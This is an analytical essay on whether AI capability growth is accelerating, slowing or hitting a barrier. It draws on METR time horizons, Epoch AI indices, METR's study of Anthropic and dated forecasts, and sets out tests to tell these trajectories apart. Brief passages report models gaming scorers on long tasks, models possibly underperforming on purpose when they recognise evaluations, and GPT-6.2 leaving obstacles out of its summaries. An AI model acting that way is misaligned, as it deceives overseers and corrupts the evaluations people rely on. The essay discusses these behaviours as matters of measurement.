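In the second row, the curve with the lower ceiling has little more than three doublings left, while the other has nearly seven. Yet that curve with the lower ceiling is only 8% below the exponential. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's corrected data imply that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that pace, 8% is 16 days of progress, so releasing a model two weeks late would produce about the same gap.

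When a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, it is only one doubling behind the exponential it followed at first. If AI capability followed such a curve and initially doubled every 129 days, someone tracking it would see progress only about four months behind the exponential trend at that point.

Real measurements are also noisy. Epoch AI gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in December 2024, a score of 135.2 on its Capabilities Index, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. That interval is about 13 points wide, but the best score among models without reasoning training had risen by only about 6 points in the previous seven months. The estimated doubling time of 129 days is also uncertain, with a range from 104 to 158 days. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 at the faster rate and about 5 at the slower one.

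### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

Researchers can still fit an S-curve to the data and estimate a ceiling from it. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani did this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had also tried an S-curve and reported that its inflection point was far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that theirs had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

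Their curve is

h(d) = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon of a model released on date d, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for test questions. The ceiling is γ, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steeply the curve rises and when. A computer adjusts all three numbers until the squared differences between the curve and METR's estimates are as small as possible.

The fitted curve depends heavily on which errors are squared. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so errors count in proportion to the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so errors count in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts 6 minutes for a model whose horizon is 1 minute, and 165 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160. Both predictions are off by 5 minutes, so they count equally in Ge and colleagues' fit. On METR's logarithmic scale, the first is off by a factor of six,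 while the second is off by about 3% and hardly counts.

Early models had time horizons of seconds or minutes, so almost any curve that stays near zero until 2023 fits them well enough when the error is measured in minutes. The shape and ceiling of the fitted curve therefore depend on the handful of models released from late 2024 onwards.

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why progress might level off soon. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1:

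h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. If b and r are both S-curves, r can start to climb as b flattens, and their product may look like a single exponential.

They prove a simplified version of this, in which several identical S-curves, spaced evenly in time, multiply together. Suppose there are two curves, each growing 2.7-fold a year on its own. At first their product grows 7.4-fold a year. After the first curve flattens, the product grows 2.7-fold a year, and after the second flattens, it stops growing unless a third technology adds a new curve.

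In their fit, the base models' inflection came in November 2024, about two months after the first reasoning model, and the inflection for reasoning would come in June 2026. They compare this version with several others by their average squared error, whose square root gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
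| Two technologies, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two technologies, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two technologies, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the table does not compare the curves fairly, so the order is weaker evidence against the exponential view than it appears. They fitted only the single S-curve to minimise the error used in the table. METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm, and the two-technology curves were fitted to predict which tasks each model would solve.

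In the last row, the two-technology exponential's error is more than eight times as large as that of METR's simple exponential. The two-technology curve becomes a simple exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could never fit worse if both were fitted to the same target. The fitting method must have produced that difference, and it may have produced some of the other differences.

All these errors also come from the same 15 models used to fit the curves, with no other models held out for testing. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this too. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

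### The measurements that followed

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so with the inflection in June 2025, the ceiling is twice that month's horizon. METR originally estimated a horizon of about an hour and a half for o3, released just before that date, and a little under two hours for Grok 4, released just after. This implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's corrected figures, according to Metavert. A few months later, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

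Part of that gap comes from a change in the test, but adjusting for the change still leaves the ceiling far below 12 hours. In January 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 137 to 214 minutes. If the ceiling rises in proportion, it comes to about five hours. Doubling GPT-5's new figure gives about seven hours, which is generous because GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection and should already have been more than halfway up the curve.

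METR's measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks. On tasks of more than eight hours, its reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, usually because the model had found a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the work. At that rate, a system that seemed to succeed on half of these tasks would have succeeded on at most 42%. But METR would have had to overstate Opus 4.6's time horizon more than twofold for the true figure to fit under a five-hour ceiling.

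So the single S-curve failed almost as soon as Ge and colleagues published it. The true curve may still have a ceiling, because one could fit a new S-curve with a higher ceiling to the newer data. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling is used up. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the growth rate at 16 hours would still be 84% of the original rate, a drop too small to detect in METR's data.

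The version with two technologies is easier to defend, since its second inflection was not due until June 2026. Until about July 2026, its projections stayed close to METR's old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, but these were also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so the old trend implied a little over three hours for the best model a year later.

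Ge and colleagues' central claim, that progress will flatten unless someone finds another technology as useful as reasoning, can't yet be tested with METR's time horizons. METR doesn't trust estimates above 16 hours, and as of October it listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The usable part of the curve ends a few months before they expected it to bend.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

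In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up, using a method that avoids the worst problem with Ge and colleagues' comparison. A flexible curve can always get close to the points it was fitted to, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted points left out of the fit. It fitted the curve to the models released up to a cut-off date, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main measure was the average prediction error over the six months after each cut-off.

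Epoch AI ran this contest between eight kinds of curve on four measures:

- its own Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- its index of mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

The simplest curve was a straight line. Others curved upwards at different rates, the most extreme being a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a specific date. Another had two straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it, and another changed slope at a point estimated from the data.

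To test how much the top-ranked curve depended on chance, Epoch AI dropped single models, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checked whether a different curve then ranked first. It also repeated the whole analysis with four ways of choosing the models, including one that used only record-breaking releases and one that used every main release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three measures, and the two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say how fast future progress would be.

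This is strong evidence against a single S-curve for the time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve slows down from the beginning, because its growth rate falls as it approaches its ceiling. The logarithm of METR's horizon sped up, which a single logistic curve can't do. Something new must have caused the speed-up, and both Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues think it was reasoning.

They differ on what happens next, and the test is less helpful here. None of Epoch AI's eight curves is an S-curve, so none could represent a gradual approach to a ceiling. Two of them allowed for a lower slope after a break, so the test could have detected an abrupt slowdown. The steep middle of a new S-curve would look very much like Epoch AI's second, faster line.

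Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. If so, the acceleration seen elsewhere depended on practice, as Reed would expect. There may also be too little data to show an acceleration, since the WeirdML results include only about a year of models from before reasoning training.

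The Capabilities Index has risen steadily since then. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. It estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The difference is too small to count as a further acceleration, and the scores show no slowdown. Ord expected a slowdown from 2027, so his forecast can't be tested yet.

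### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders can learn from released models what a company could do some months ago. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff (about two and a half full-time equivalents) studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They held around 15 interviews and also examined figures on training compute, staffing and AI use, but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

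The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, mostly internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal tests to Epoch AI's public data, so a point on AECI may not equal a point on Epoch's index. However, METR only needed to compare Anthropic's pace with the company's own past pace.

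METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, if a model's odds of solving a particular hard problem used to triple in a year, they would now rise about eightfold.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

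When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The first would matter more, because the headline figure is the ratio of the current rate of improvement to the earlier one. If Anthropic's models now gain 19 points a year and used to gain 10, the acceleration is 1.9. If better tests of the early models showed that they had gained 13.5 points a year, the acceleration would drop to 1.4, even with the current rate unchanged. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

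### How much of it is due to AI

A faster pace could simply come from more computing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd raised this as a possible reason Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. He pointed out that the model cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A company that makes one unusually big jump in size gets future progress early and can't keep making such jumps. Todd also allowed that one model might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the index and had caught up.

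METR saw the company's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. This finding, one of its firmest, removes the explanation that would have made the speed-up most clearly temporary. METR had not expected this. Because returns to research usually diminish and past progress depended on ever more compute, it had reasoned that a marked acceleration would need some other input to grow remarkably fast.

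AI labour is the obvious candidate for the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its old level and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old level. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and has not published a calculation that would let others check it.

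Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. They said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

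Both figures could be true. By Amdahl's law, if AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half alone, the work overall would go 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the pace would only double, and AI would have to take on more of the work to speed it up further. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training, but that researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

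METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data and computing for training or experiments. It saw no significant bottleneck. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it says it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion from the public version.

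This is the best evidence so far against an imminent stall, because METR could directly observe what Ord, Villalobos and others had to estimate from outside. But it covers only one year at one company and has no bearing on whether spending can keep growing after that. A doubled pace also does not show that the loop can sustain itself, which Naam doubts.

### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. The conclusions did depend on the removed material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Even those who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret, and METR writes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

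METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment. One METR staff member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR adds that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides computing between capability and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

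It is hard to tell which impression Anthropic has an interest in giving, because a company about to sell shares may gain from seeming to accelerate, while one that has called for a slower pace may prefer to seem restrained. The redactions could hide evidence for or against acceleration. METR's staff saw all the redacted material and still disagreed among themselves.

Others thought METR had been slow to notice the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the companies had been reporting it for months, and that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration continues. METR's data show one clear change of pace, which is about equally consistent with further acceleration, a one-time shift to a faster steady rate, and the fast middle of an S-curve.

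Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions if AI dramatically accelerates its progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

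### What can fake a plateau or hide one

False plateaus most often appear when a test runs out of hard questions. Suppose a model's ability rises by two units a year on Epoch AI's scale, and all the questions in a test are equally difficult. Its score might go from 12% to 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The yearly gains would be 38, 38, 10 and less than 2 percentage points, so the score would follow an S-curve even though ability rises at a constant rate.

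This happened with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its creator helped write a harder one called Humanity's Last Exam. Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 13.4% when the new test came out in early 2025, and that Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. MMLU scores alone would not have shown that rise.

Combining many tests into one index delays saturation as long as some of the tests are still hard. Scores on the tests in Anthropic's index are increasingly close to the maximum, which is one of METR's caveats. This would more likely hide an acceleration than create the appearance of one, because the newest models' scores have the least room to rise.

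Faulty questions lower the maximum further. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90% and seems to have got stuck. Lucky guesses raise the minimum in the same way. For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI corrects for both:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

If the guessing rate is 25% and the maximum achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% is corrected to 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the maximum, and nobody knows the maximum for a new test until a model reaches it.

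The time horizon METR can measure also has a maximum. A graph that plotted every result above 16 hours as 16 would go flat once systems passed that mark, no matter how fast they kept improving.

The choice of scale can also hide a slowdown. Suppose the best time horizon rises from 8 hours to 14, 22 and then 32 in successive half-years. On a linear graph, progress appears to speed up because the gains are 6, 8 and 10 hours. But the percentage gains shrink, from 75% to 57% and then 45%.

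The AECI, like METR's horizon, uses only work that a program or another model can grade, so it might not show a barrier in other fields. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overstated the acceleration. METR says it may also have understated the acceleration, because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

Finally, the public curve leaves out the newest systems. The METR study included three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz concedes that with released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. Their inclusion is also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published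 with Haiku 5.5.

The delay between training and release makes the public record an unreliable measure of progress. Progress can look stalled while a company withholds models, and if the company then releases several at once, outsiders see a year of progress as a sudden leap. Training pauses like OpenAI's in 2026 can also flatten the curve, even when progress hasn't hit a technical limit.

METR returned to public models on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure" even as they improve. If tests keep falling behind the systems, researchers might not be able to tell a real plateau from the limit of the tests.

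## Which observations would tell the trajectories apart

The record up to late 2026 fits several trajectories, so another point on the same graph may do little to tell them apart. The table therefore lists what each trajectory predicts for six possible measurements. Fresh tasks are secret tasks written after a model has finished training, so the model can't have practised them. Growth is measured on a logarithmic scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

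| Observable | Continued acceleration | Slowdown | Reversal | Domain-specific barrier | Predictions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate on fresh tasks | Rises | Falls but stays above zero | Below zero | Zero in the blocked field only | None |
| Gain per unit of added compute | As large as before, or larger | Shrinks but stays above zero | As large as before | Zero in the blocked field only | Acceleration and reversal |
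| Generation time | Shrinks | Stops shrinking, or lengthens | Lengthens | May still shrink | Acceleration and barrier; slowdown and reversal |
| Gap between checkable and other work | May widen, then narrows | About the same | About the same | Keeps widening | Slowdown and reversal |
| Share of research done without human help | Rises towards all of it | Levels off | Falls | Levels off, if research needs the blocked skill | Slowdown and barrier |
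| Old skills retested on new models | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | All except reversal |

A measurement can't distinguish two trajectories that predict the same result. Retesting old skills, for example, can reveal a reversal but can't tell the other trajectories apart. In the second row, reversal and acceleration predict the same result because a developer that has lost half its chips gains as much as before from getting one back.

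Only growth in performance on fresh tasks should differ across all four trajectories, and researchers would have to measure several fields separately to see the differences. Even then, very slow growth is hard to distinguish from none.

### What can mislead

A growth rate can change for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. In November Epoch AI's index put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level, although Anthropic had previously trailed. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sees some chance that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic partly reflects catching up. A company that was catching up should slow to its rival's pace once it draws level, while one whose AI is speeding up its research should keep its faster pace, and pull ahead unless the rival is accelerating too. The next few releases from both companies may therefore distinguish these explanations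 better than the last few did.

Generation times are also easy to misread, because companies can release smaller improvements more often. A developer that gains 10 points every eight months and one that gains 5 points every four months both gain 15 points a year. Shorter generations mean faster progress only if each one still brings a similar gain. Generation time is better measured between the dates when training finished than between release dates.

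The gap between checkable and other work is harder to measure, but developers publish some relevant results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test based on long projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. It scored 9 points higher on a test of scientific work at a computer. These results are some evidence against a barrier in professional work, though OpenAI chose which tests to include in its product announcement. The two gains can't be compared directly, because a point may be harder to gain on one test than on the other.

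We could infer a barrier only if AI stopped improving in the slower field. A widening gap between fields would not be enough, because Naam expects superintelligence in formal mathematics and parts of programming even without an intelligence explosion, and Forethought expects AI research to pull ahead before other fields catch up.

The share of research that AI does without human help depends on what one counts. Anthropic's figures, which Naam cites, show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously. Counting whole projects would give a lower share than counting tasks, because errors accumulate over a long project. The share could also level off without any technical barrier if a company keeps people involved for safety.

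OpenAI's own ratings have the same limitation. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached it, according to their earlier card. The tests involve finding out why experiments failed, writing faster code for a chip, training a small language model in less time, improving a trained model on a fixed budget, and entering machine-learning competitions.

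Most of those tasks have results that a computer can score, so the rating is good evidence that AI can do more of the engineering. That is consistent with acceleration, slowdown and a barrier in research judgement. The rating is much weaker evidence about whether AI can decide what to investigate.

GPT-6.2 also shows how a model can seem to get worse when it has improved. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in tests on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work, because the company tightened its restrictions. That change isn't a loss of capability, though a customer might reasonably call it a step backwards.

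The biology results are less clear. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, but one outside evaluator found large improvements and another found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is a guess, but OpenAI did find more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated than it found in GPT-6 Astra. To establish a reversal, researchers would have to run the old and new models on the same questions, get similar results from several evaluators, and show that no available system still had the lost skill.

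### Adding inputs

A slowdown and a barrier are the hardest pair to tell apart. Waiting would eventually help, but developers can find out sooner by adding computing, data or labour and measuring what changes. In a slowdown, these additions still bring some improvement, though less each time, while at a barrier they bring none in the blocked field until someone changes the method.

Suppose two fields start with the same score, and a developer repeatedly quadruples the computing used for training. The scores below are invented:

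| Training compute | Field that is slowing down | Blocked field |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50 | 50 |
| 4× | 56 | 52 |
| 16× | 60 | 52 |
| 64× | 63 | 52 |
| 64× with a new method | 66 | 61 |

In the slowing field, the gains shrink from 6 points to 4 and then 3 but don't stop. In the blocked field, quadrupling the computing twice more adds nothing, while a new method adds 9 points with no extra computing.

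The test can rule out a barrier only within the range it covers. If the gains in the first field continue as 6, 4, 3 and so on (12/2, 12/3, 12/4), they add up without limit. If they instead halve each time, as 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, their total stays below 12 and the score never reaches 62. The two patterns differ by only one point on the second quadrupling, so a developer who stopped there could easily mistake one for the other.

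A good version of the test would go as follows:

1. Choose several fields, such as formal proofs, software repair, legal drafting and planning experiments, so that some have automatic scores and others don't. Write fresh tasks for each field and save some for later years.
2. Train versions of the same system with increasing amounts of computing, without changing the method. Vary the amount of data separately, because a field may be short of data while having plenty of computing.
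3. Have experts compare the results in pairs without knowing which version produced them. Mix in work by an older model and by people, including some of the best in the field.
4. Wherever scores stay flat, try a different method with the same inputs.

The human work is included to test the graders. If they can't tell outstanding human work from ordinary work, a flat score may mean that the systems have improved beyond the graders' ability to judge them. Grading should also be blind, unlike when Kirgis and colleagues had researchers review AI-written papers. The graders need to see the underlying work as well as the system's summary, because the summary can omit problems. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met.

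Small tests can miss small gains. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points either way, so a new version that truly wins 55% of the time could easily appear no better than the old one. Cutting the margin to 2 points requires about 2,500 comparisons, which take a lot of expert time in a field like law.

Testing a system in several fields at once helps identify the cause of a plateau. If scores go flat in all of them together, the cause is likely something they share, such as a fault in the training or the test. If scores stay flat in one field while the same system keeps improving in others, a barrier specific to that field is much more likely.

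Keeping the method fixed matters because methods usually improve along with computing. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025, largely without bigger training runs. Dividing that gain by the year's extra computing would credit computing for what better methods achieved. Khatri and colleagues found that small technical changes can raise the ceiling on performance, so a single run that levels off may only reflect a poor choice of settings. Researchers should try the main methods already in use before announcing a barrier to current methods.

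Test scores could also flatten while ability rises if larger models are better at recognising tests and some deliberately underperform when they recognise one. Hiding the test tasks among ordinary work would make this less likely.

Nobody can afford to train a model with 64 times the computing used for today's largest, but a developer could test a series of models that starts much smaller and ends at about the size of its current leading system. This would show whether and where recent increases in computing helped, but not whether the next increase will. Giving a finished model more time to answer costs much less, but it measures the benefit of longer thinking rather than more training, and a field could stop improving with one while still improving with the other.

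### How much a flat year should change one's mind

Even a well-run test leaves some uncertainty. Bayes' rule describes how far a new observation should shift someone's beliefs. The calculation multiplies each trajectory's probability before the observation by the chance of seeing that observation if the trajectory is correct, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

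Suppose researchers measure how well AI systems choose which experiments to run, using fresh tasks and blind grading. Scores stay flat for a year while computing grows as usual and other fields improve. All the numbers below are illustrative, including the starting beliefs:

| Trajectory | Belief at the start | Chance of a flat year | Belief after a flat year | Chance of three flat months | Belief after three flat months |
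|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued acceleration | 40% | 5% | 8% | 70% | 36% |
| Slowdown | 35% | 20% | 27% | 80% | 36% |
| Reversal | 5% | 10% | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| Barrier in this field | 20% | 80% | 63% | 95% | 24% |

Multiplying the 20% prior probability of a barrier by the 80% chance of a flat year if there is one gives 16%. The same calculation gives 2% for acceleration, 7% for slowdown and 0.5% for reversal, for a total of 25.5%. A flat year therefore raises the probability of a barrier from 20% to 16/25.5, or about 63%.

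Three flat months raise the probability of a barrier only from 20% to 24%. Short pauses are common on every trajectory because new models come out months apart and measurements in a single field are noisy. An observation separates two trajectories better the more its likelihood differs between them. A flat year is 16 times as likely under a barrier as under continued acceleration, while three flat months are only about 1.4 times as likely.

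Acceleration would produce a flat quarter 70% of the time but a flat year only 5% of the time. If quarters were independent, the figure for a flat year would be 24% (0.7⁴). It is lower because a company that delays a model usually releases it a quarter or two later, so a jump often follows a pause. A delay is therefore a plausible explanation for one flat quarter but is unlikely to explain four in a row.

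Context can greatly weaken this evidence. If the leading companies had withheld their best models all year, flat public results would be likely on any trajectory. If the chances of a flat year rose to 40% for acceleration, 50% for slowdown and 40% for reversal, but stayed at 80% for a barrier, the final probability of a barrier would fall from 63% to 31%.

A flat year would narrow the disagreement between people with different starting beliefs, but not end it. An optimist who started at 80% for acceleration, 15% for slowdown, 1% for reversal and 4% for a barrier would end at 39% for acceleration and 31% for a barrier. Beliefs will converge this way only if both sides write down beforehand how likely a flat year is under each trajectory. Otherwise, each side can decide afterward that its own view had predicted one.

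### Forecasts that will serve as tests

Several people have now put dates on their predictions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI-driven research leads to superintelligence. The group revised its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work.

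Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, fears much more sudden change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him on the chance of a catastrophe within six months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives an earlier, more sceptical forecast and tries to state Anthropic's prediction precisely enough to test.

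| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | The powerful AI that Anthropic predicted | Early 2027 | About 6% |
| Christiano | A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government | May 2027 | A "reasonable chance" |
| Christiano | Immensely powerful superintelligence | November 2027 | One in three |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" |
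| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| OpenAI | A system that can advance deep learning research | March 2028 | A company target |
| Ord | Appreciable slowing | From 2027 | Expected |

A miss would be only weak evidence against some of these forecasts. Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year, so he thinks it probably won't. Suppose a sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.4, because the sceptic gave that result 95% and Christiano gave it about 67%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours Christiano by a factor of nearly seven. His forecast of a disaster by May is even harder to score, because a "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

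Redwood Research's date, early 2027, comes first, but it will test little except Anthropic's prediction. A 6% forecast already implies that powerful AI probably won't arrive by then, so its absence would be almost no evidence about 2030. The Redwood post criticizes Anthropic for not giving intermediate predictions that people could have checked along the way.

The AI Futures Project's pair of forecasts is more useful, because AI could reach one milestone without the other. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives but AI still can't do most white-collar work a year or two later, Reed's view that self-improvement doesn't carry over to other fields would look much stronger. If AI does all the programming by the end of 2027 while people still choose the experiments, the obstacle would probably be research judgement, or "research taste", which many people already consider the main limit. If both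 milestones arrive on time, it would be very hard to argue that there is a barrier below superintelligence.

If neither arrives and Anthropic's rate of progress has returned to its old level, the acceleration METR found was probably temporary. If the rate is instead still about twice the old level, AI's help may have given a lasting boost without starting an explosion. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

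The AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed back their dates for a superhuman programmer during 2025, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that has compared its predictions with theirs. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved those dates closer again. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that AI would automate coding in 2028 if events kept unfolding at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland had moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

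A large change of mind can be reasonable. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that benchmarks showed. If a rival view had given it 40%, the observation should multiply the odds of that view over his old one by ten. According to Mowshowitz, another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's estimate. But those who changed their minds drew heavily on METR's redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR overestimated the acceleration, their forecasts would probably all be wrong for the same reason.

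Naam proposes tracking the length of tasks AI can complete in real research, rather than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time without help averaged about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026 and was similar in July. *AI 2027* had predicted about 11 hours by July, 44 times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that this length grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

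To go from 15 minutes of research without people's help to a 40-hour working week, OpenAI's models would need a little over seven doublings. At the pace METR measured on its own tasks, one doubling about every 129 days, they would get there in early 2029. To get there by the end of 2027, they would need to double the length about every ten weeks from July 2026. If they do, Naam's main evidence against a fast takeoff will no longer hold. If they still need people's help to get through an hour of research at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecasts will almost certainly have failed.

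Naam admits that OpenAI's research tasks differ from METR's benchmark tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. The tasks may also change over time, since researchers who trust a better model are likely to give it harder ones. A flat line could then hide real improvement. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to give each new model the same sample of past research problems, without access to the old solutions.

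Lifland says the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam's data from OpenAI are far behind it. Both can be true if AI makes researchers much faster but still often needs their help. The two results also come from different companies, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because its published figures are less detailed than OpenAI's. If Anthropic measured how well its AI does research tasks unaided, using OpenAI's method, it would be much easier to tell whether the companies differ or only the measurements do.

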